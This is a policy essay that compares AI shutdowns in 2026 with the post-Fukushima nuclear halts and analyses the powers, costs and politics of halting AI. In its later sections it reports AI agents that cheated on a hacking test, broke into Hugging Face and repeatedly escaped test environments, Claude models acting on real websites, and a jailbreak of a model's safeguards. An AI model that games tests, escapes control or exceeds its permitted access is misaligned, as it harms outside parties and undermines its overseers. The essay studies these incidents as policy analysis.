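| US export letter | Used in June 2026 | Nothing in public beforehand |
| EU power to request withdrawal | In force since August 2026 | That the request is necessary and appropriate |
| British last-resort power | Rejected by the government | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI helped cause an emergency |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | A significant risk of catastrophic harm |
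| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a court |

Neither Japan's nor Germany's halt would have passed the test in Anthropic's draft bill. Even at Hamaoka, the 87% earthquake risk over 30 years works out to just under 7% a year if the chance is the same each year, and a judge might well not consider that imminent. Germany's experts had found its plants robust. A court could use the strict test to stop an AI system that was already doing great harm, but it would almost never allow a precautionary halt of similar models after an accident, like the one Germany ordered for reactors in 2011.

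### Companies, data centres and copies

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers reach the model over the internet. A closed model is therefore easier to halt than a fleet of reactors. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", yet the government had to write to only one company. Angela Merkel, by contrast, needed the cooperation of several state governments to close seven old reactors.

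A thorough halt would also need the help of companies that resell access to models, since some might keep passing on requests. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised business customers to check for this and to look for software that might call the suspended models without anyone noticing.

A government could also go to the owners of the data centres. Amazon and Microsoft have 70–80% of the British public cloud market, according to a competition authority figure quoted by the MP Chi Onwurah in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). But their data centres also run tax systems, health records and online shops. Switching off a whole building to stop one model would disrupt critical services too, as TEPCO's rolling blackouts did.

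Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, also used the Fable shutdown to argue that Britain depends too much on foreign technology. British users lost access to the model because of a decision in Washington. Japan and Germany shut down reactors that mainly served their own voters, who could punish or reward the politicians responsible. When a government halts AI, much of the disruption can fall on people abroad who cannot vote it out, which may make a halt easier to order.

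The British government's argument against having its own power to switch off AI holds for some dangers but not others. Blocking a model in Britain does nothing to stop criminals abroad from using it to attack British banks. But switching off a malfunctioning AI system inside a British hospital network could help a great deal, even if the same model keeps running in France.

Open-weight models are much harder to stop. Their developers, such as DeepSeek in China, publish the weights, so anyone can download and keep a copy. A model with 600 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But running it at a useful speed takes about eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. A government could therefore stop most large-scale use of such a model by giving orders to cloud companies. Those orders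 would not stop universities, medium-sized companies or other governments from using it, or people from running smaller models on laptops.

If an accident involved only the most capable closed models, a halt would be easier to bear because people could use copies of open-weight models instead. But nobody could recall every copy of an open-weight model involved in an accident, even if the law required it.

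### Substitutes, and how much people rely on AI

Losing one AI model among several is more like losing one power station than losing all the reactors. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, or to a competitor's model. Greenberg Traurig warned that switching might take some work, because a company may have promised its own customers that it would test a model before using it or handle data in a certain way.

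Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so hardly anyone can have reorganised a business around it. The shutdown therefore did not test what happens when an embedded AI system is switched off. Who regained access first is more informative. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the first customers to get Mythos 5 back were "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Officials presumably thought that these customers needed it most or would use it most safely.

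Large companies are building AI into work that is hard to interrupt. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give its Claude models to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that DXC, another technology company, will integrate them into systems that banks and airlines rely on. The number of users does not measure dependence very well, because someone who uses AI to polish emails can easily do without it, while an airline that has removed its older system may be unable to rebook passengers without AI.

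A better measure would resemble a power grid's reserve margin and show how much of the work could still be done without AI. Governments may find it hard to calculate. Onwurah told the Commons that she had asked for seven years how much the British government depends on Amazon and Microsoft, and that nobody tracks this across departments. Japan's 2012 electricity forecast was too pessimistic, but officials at least knew the capacity of every plant.

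In 2023, objections from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the coding output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. It found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that people made much more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. The economists' later study, with a larger sample, found more mixed effects, including a brief rise in output among less experienced programmers. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy lost access, and developers still remembered how to work without it, so a block today would probably be more disruptive.

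Failures of ordinary computer systems give some idea of how much harm switching off AI could do. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped the British retailer Marks & Spencer from selling online for weeks, although its shops stayed open. Onwurah said its half-year profit fell from £390 million to £3 million. Another attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and cost an estimated £1.6–2.1 billion, including losses at its suppliers. An orderly halt would avoid some of this damage, but the attacks show how expensive it is for a company to lose a system that runs its operations, rather than one that helps its staff work faster.

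### A company without AI for a month

Suppose an insurer has to handle 20,000 claims a month. Without AI, a trained employee can handle 200, so the company used to need 100 employees. With AI, which costs 50,000 euros a month, an employee can check 1,000 claims, so the company needs only 20. Then the government halts AI for one month.

If the insurer kept its other 80 employees and its old software, it can move those employees back to claims and answer every customer on time. They had been doing other work worth 5,000 euros a month each. The company loses 400,000 euros' worth of that work but saves the 50,000 euros it would have paid for AI, so the halt costs it 350,000 euros.

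If the company has let the 80 people go, the remaining 20 can handle only 4,000 claims, and 16,000 customers have to wait. At 100 euros per late claim in penalties and lost business, the halt costs 1.55 million euros after subtracting the saved AI fee. Once the AI is back, the company needs another eight months to clear the backlog if it can handle 10% more than its normal load.

With *R* former employees still in the company, the cost in euros is

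cost = 5,000*R* + 100 × (16,000 − 200*R*) − 50,000.

| Former claims staff kept in other jobs | Late claims | Cost of the halt in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 1,550,000 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 950,000 |
| 60 | 4,000 | 650,000 |
| 80 | 0 | 350,000 |

Temporary workers would not help much in a single month. Suppose a temp costs 6,000 euros a month, trains for two weeks and then works at half speed. The temp handles 50 claims in the first month, which saves 5,000 euros, and saves 10,000 euros in the second. So hiring temps pays only if the halt lasts long enough, which the insurer cannot know in advance. And if every insurer loses AI at the same time, there will not be enough trained people to hire.

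The example also shows why spare capacity tends to disappear. Paying the 80 people 4,000 euros a month each to stand by, with no other work to do, would cost the insurer 320,000 euros a month. They would prevent 1.6 million euros of losses in each month without AI. Keeping them would therefore save money only if AI were unavailable for more than a fifth of the time, or almost two and a half months a year, which no sensible manager expects.

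A government that wanted to be able to halt AI could require hospitals, banks and electricity companies to keep enough people who can do the work by hand, as TEPCO had to keep reserve power plants. Keeping these people would cost money every year, as reserve plants do, and most of the benefit would go to the public rather than to the hospitals and companies.

### Halting training and halting inference

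A halt to inference would affect the insurer the same day, while a halt to training would cost it nothing at first. So after an accident, a government would probably prefer to halt training.

Whether a halt to training would make anyone safer depends on what went wrong. If the accident showed that AI was becoming too capable to control, a halt would address the problem by stopping the development of more capable models. But if people were using a model already in service to attack hospitals, halting training would not stop them, because that model would still be running.

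The June order, by contrast, stopped the public from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It also applied only to foreign nationals, so the company's American employees could lawfully keep using the suspended models. Ending public access is therefore not enough if the danger is that a model might do harm from inside the company that made it.

In practice, it is hard to separate a halt to training AI models from a halt to using them. The same chips can do both, and developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. From outside, a data centre doing this looks much like one serving customers. A strict ban on training could also prevent developers from retraining a released model to fix a safety problem. A sensible ban would therefore have to allow repairs, which would give companies a reason to describe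 improvements as repairs.

### Rivalry between countries

When Japan idled its reactors, its factories had to pay more for electricity, which helped competitors in South Korea and China a little, but nobody thought the shutdown gave another country a decisive advantage. Many people think a country that halted AI on its own would give another country such an advantage, because whoever builds the most capable systems first might gain a lasting military and economic lead.

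This worry was visible even during the short June shutdown. When the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return in part, the department's spokesman stressed that it had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI". Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry.

The worry about losing a lead to a rival is much stronger for a halt to training than for a halt to inference. A country that is six months ahead loses its lead if it stops training for six months while its rival continues at the same speed. If it instead stops public use of its models for a month and keeps developing new ones, it loses sales and some productivity, but its research lead may hardly change.

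Even a halt to training might help a rival less than this suggests. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities through distillation. To the extent that they do, they depend on the leader and would slow down once it stopped releasing better models. They would not stop altogether, however, and the leader cannot be sure how much of their progress is their own.

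The usual reply to the argument from rivalry is that countries could agree to stop together and check that the others have. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Governments could declare where their chips are, and inspectors could count them and check what they are being used for. Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare such checks, among other measures, in advance.

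Such checks could be imperfect as long as they caught a cheat before it gained much. Suppose that training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips for three months. A country that had hidden 5,000 chips would need five years to do the same amount of computing, which gives inspectors plenty of time. But if better methods tripled what each chip could achieve every year, the country would need only about 20 months. An agreement would therefore have to limit research as well, or become stricter over time.

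Neither Japan nor Germany needed such an agreement, and reaching one would probably be the hardest part of copying their shutdowns. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1987 treaty to let each other inspect their missile sites, so deep distrust does not make verification impossible. But missiles are easier to count than uses of a chip, and that treaty took years to negotiate, while an AI accident might keep the public's attention for only a few months.

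Some halts would not need an agreement. A country that switched off one faulty model, or kept AI out of its power grid for a year, would give up very little to its rivals. The argument from rivalry is strongest against a broad halt to development, the kind that most people who hope for a warning shot want.

### Restarting AI after a halt

An AI model's stored weights do not wear out while it is switched off. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, according to MeriTalk, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers around the world the next day. Bove (2026) reports that the government and Anthropic had spent the time since the order working on the model's safeguards. Sendai 1, the quickest Japanese reactor to return under the new rules, took 25 months from application to restart. Much of the difference comes from how long the approvals took, but the reactor's owner also had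 to build new defences and test old pumps.

A long halt would be harder to reverse because AI chips would lose much of their value. If a company buys 10 billion euros' worth of chips and expects to replace them with better ones after five years, a two-year halt wastes about 4 billion euros, even if the chips still work. A reactor that could run for 60 years loses only about 3% of its life in two years, and Japan changed its law in 2023 so that owners can add the idle years to the end of a reactor's operating life. If the halt covered only certain AI models, the chips would keep some of their value because the company could use them for something else.

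AI researchers would leave too, because they could find work in countries without a halt more easily than Japanese reactor operators could. Some might have to leave their projects immediately, since the June order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models they had helped to build. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls of this kind would make it very hard for American companies to attract foreign researchers.

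Customers would adapt to a halt. After a few months without AI, the insurer in the example would have trained new staff and repaired its old software, so the halt would cost it less each month. Japanese electricity users adapted similarly. But the insurer would invest in staff and software only if it expected the halt to last. German companies could plan around the reactors' fixed closing dates, but a company that knows AI could return within a day of a minister lifting the halt has good reason to wait instead of hiring.

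## What governments and companies did after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some commentators called this a warning shot, so it is a first, weak test of whether a warning shot leads to a halt. No government responded by switching off a model that the public was using. OpenAI shut down an unreleased research model, members of Congress demanded answers, and California sued.

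The table adds other cases from the same year in which somebody stopped an AI system, or asked a company to.

| Case | Who acted, and by what power | What stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, June | US Commerce Department, by an export order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for up to 19 days | Anthropic's other models |
| Release of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | General access, for about two months at most | Access for approved customers |
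| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, by its own decision | One hacking test and a research model, with no date for their return | OpenAI's products |
| Unintended actions by Claude, October | Anthropic, by its own decision | Live internet access in internal tests | The models on sale |
| Driverless cars in a closed section of freeway, November | California, which controls permits | Waymo's driverless freeway rides | Its rides on city streets |
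| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | National Security Agency, by request | Nothing that the companies announced | The research, with tighter access to the findings |

### The June order came before the break-in

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June took two models out of public use, but no accident had prompted it. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

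The amount of harm evidently did not decide the response, since the public lost access to two models over a flaw that had hurt nobody, but no product was withdrawn after a real break-in at another company. In June, officials were worried about a model that anyone could buy, and the fault had a quick fix. In July, only a few OpenAI employees could use the main model involved. OpenAI had already blocked the test by the time it told the public, so there was little left for a government order to stop.

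Later in June, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's models about two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the request, which probably made refusing look risky. By late August, GPT-5.6 was commercially available.

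### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff began investigating after a monitoring alert on 19 July. The next day they found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. They blocked the hacking test that the agents had been trying to cheat on and cut off outside network access for the research systems involved.

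By 23 July OpenAI had shut down everything running on the main model and closely related models. Two days later it stopped all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it. The halt was complete for this model, but no customer lost anything because only a small number of employees had ever used it.

On 29 July OpenAI found one more version of the model still in use and shut it down too. The company wanted the model off and controlled its own systems, yet it found the last version nine days after linking its agents to the break-in. A government ordering the same shutdown would probably have had to take the company's word that it was complete.

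GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model then on sale, had also taken part in the break-in. OpenAI left it on the market, arguing that the agents in the test had fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the model on sale, although the company was judging its own product.

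The response slowed OpenAI down. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the break-in also led the company to slow the release of a model.

Some of the changes are meant to last. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a system that would automatically end a test if nobody answered the alert. Like Japan's inspection rule, these measures make stopping the default when people are unsure or slow to act. But they cover the company's own experiments, where a false alarm wastes some computing time without affecting customers.

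Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

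Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations as a precaution. This made it harder to test models that will browse the web for customers. The company did not apply the restriction to people who pay for Claude.

### Washington's response

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

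President Trump was more hesitant. On 29 July he told reporters, "We're looking at controls," but added, "I don't want to restrict." He said he worried that restrictions could leave the United States second to China (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*).

Congress mostly asked for information:

- On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).
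- A week later, 29 members wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic. Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* reports that they wanted both chief executives to testify under oath. Both companies replied, but Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the effort, told OpenAI that its response was "insufficient", according to Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026).
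- In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions.

It is hard to know how much effect the break-in would have had by itself, because legislators also had other concerns about AI. Hawley's letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that the senators then negotiating a bipartisan safety bill were responding largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

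Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in mid-September to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, appeared at the White House with Trump and AI executives. He promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

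Interest continued through the autumn, however. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety and cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as a reason. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls the number of Republicans notable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills by early December that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. A White House group called the SI Force had also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

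More than 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, none of the three bills had become law. Germany's parliament voted to close its reactors less than 16 weeks after the earthquake, but it had an earlier nuclear phase-out law to work from.

The Center for a New American Security warned in 2025 that an AI disaster could bring excessive regulation, but in 2026 it worried that Washington would do too little. Its *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) appeared six days after OpenAI's disclosure. It recommends more research on making AI follow human intentions and a larger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main group of AI testers. That centre gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart.

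The commentary's other two recommendations relate more directly to the break-in. It recommends extending the government's review of new models to those that companies use only internally, because no federal body was overseeing those models. It also recommends requiring companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI itself apparently did not know about the break-in until about a week after it happened, so officials who rely on voluntary disclosure may learn of such events late or never. The commentary calls the incident a warning shot but does not ask for a halt to any model.

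### California's lawsuit

California went further than Congress when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's main company in a San Francisco court on 16 November. He alleges that they misled the public about safety and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances (activities that interfere with rights a community shares).

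In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own findings partly support him. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Similarly, in 2011 TEPCO had calculations of a high tsunami that it had not acted on.

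Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, and that the company admitted this to investigators but had told the public about only 27 of the incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

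The court orders Bonta is seeking could matter more than the money. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices. An order to end a public nuisance could restrict how OpenAI tests models, but these demands would not by themselves take ChatGPT offline.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it had produced since July. The first point is fair, as Anthropic's disclosures confirm, but other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's. The lawsuit had not stopped anything by early December. Courts can be slow to rule, and German courts took almost two years to rule on the Biblis shutdown.

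### Waymo and the power to withhold permission

California already requires companies to hold a state permit to run driverless cars, which are one use of AI. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around police cars. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the country, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

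A week later, Waymo's cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. California was able to withdraw permission for one kind of road and leave the rest in place. The restriction also caused the public little inconvenience, because passengers could still take a slower route or find a human driver.

Waymo needed permission to keep operating, as Japan's reactor operators did, so the state did not have to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent or wait for a legislature to create a new power. Waymo then went beyond what California required, as Chubu Electric had when it agreed to close Hamaoka without an order. Both companies depended on officials' goodwill for the rest of their business.

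The danger was also easier to grasp than in OpenAI's case, since a car on a closed freeway can kill a construction worker. Some of the firmness of California's response may be due to that rather than to the permit system. But the state has also used its permits to impose a much bigger halt. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. As in Germany, a suspension turned into an exit, though Cruise had also been losing a lot of money.

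### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the methods that keep data and payments secret. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), which relays the report, the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it.

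The two companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

A pause could give banks and governments time to replace weak cryptography before criminals learn how to break it. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA was urging "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strongest if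 rivals are close behind, but even a short pause could help a lot if they are a year behind.

The request was to stop studying one subject, so every model would have stayed in service even if the companies had agreed. Officials also did not publicly threaten an order. They had used one against Anthropic in June, and both companies presumably knew that officials could try another, but restricting the findings may have been enough to satisfy the officials.

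### How the break-in differed from Fukushima

The harm at Hugging Face was small. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said its services kept working normally. Fukushima, by contrast, is one of two nuclear accidents to receive the highest rating on the international severity scale, as CNAS noted in its 2025 essay.

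The long evacuation after Fukushima kept giving journalists and politicians a reason to talk about the accident, but nobody had to leave home because of the break-in. Hugging Face replaced the stolen passwords and repaired the flaws. Its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, so the main victim of the incident was not asking anyone to switch off OpenAI's models.

The agents' break-in also produced no pictures like those of the explosions at Fukushima, and it was over before the public heard about it. OpenAI named itself as the source on 21 July and published its technical report five weeks later. Coleman (2026) suggested in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that people had not panicked because details were emerging too slowly to give them much basis for an opinion.

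This also makes polls hard to interpret. Even before the break-in, most Americans were deeply sceptical about the benefits of AI, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. An autumn poll showing hostility to AI would therefore be weak evidence of the incident's effect unless the pollster had asked the same question in the spring. Even then, the researchers' public warnings in September could have caused part of any change.

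A rough calculation shows that the mild response is weak evidence about what governments would do after a worse accident. Suppose one theory is that governments would halt widely used AI after a disaster, and another is that they never would. The chance of a halt after an incident as small as this one might be 5% if the first theory is true and 1% if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely, and then saw no halt, should still give the first a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%.
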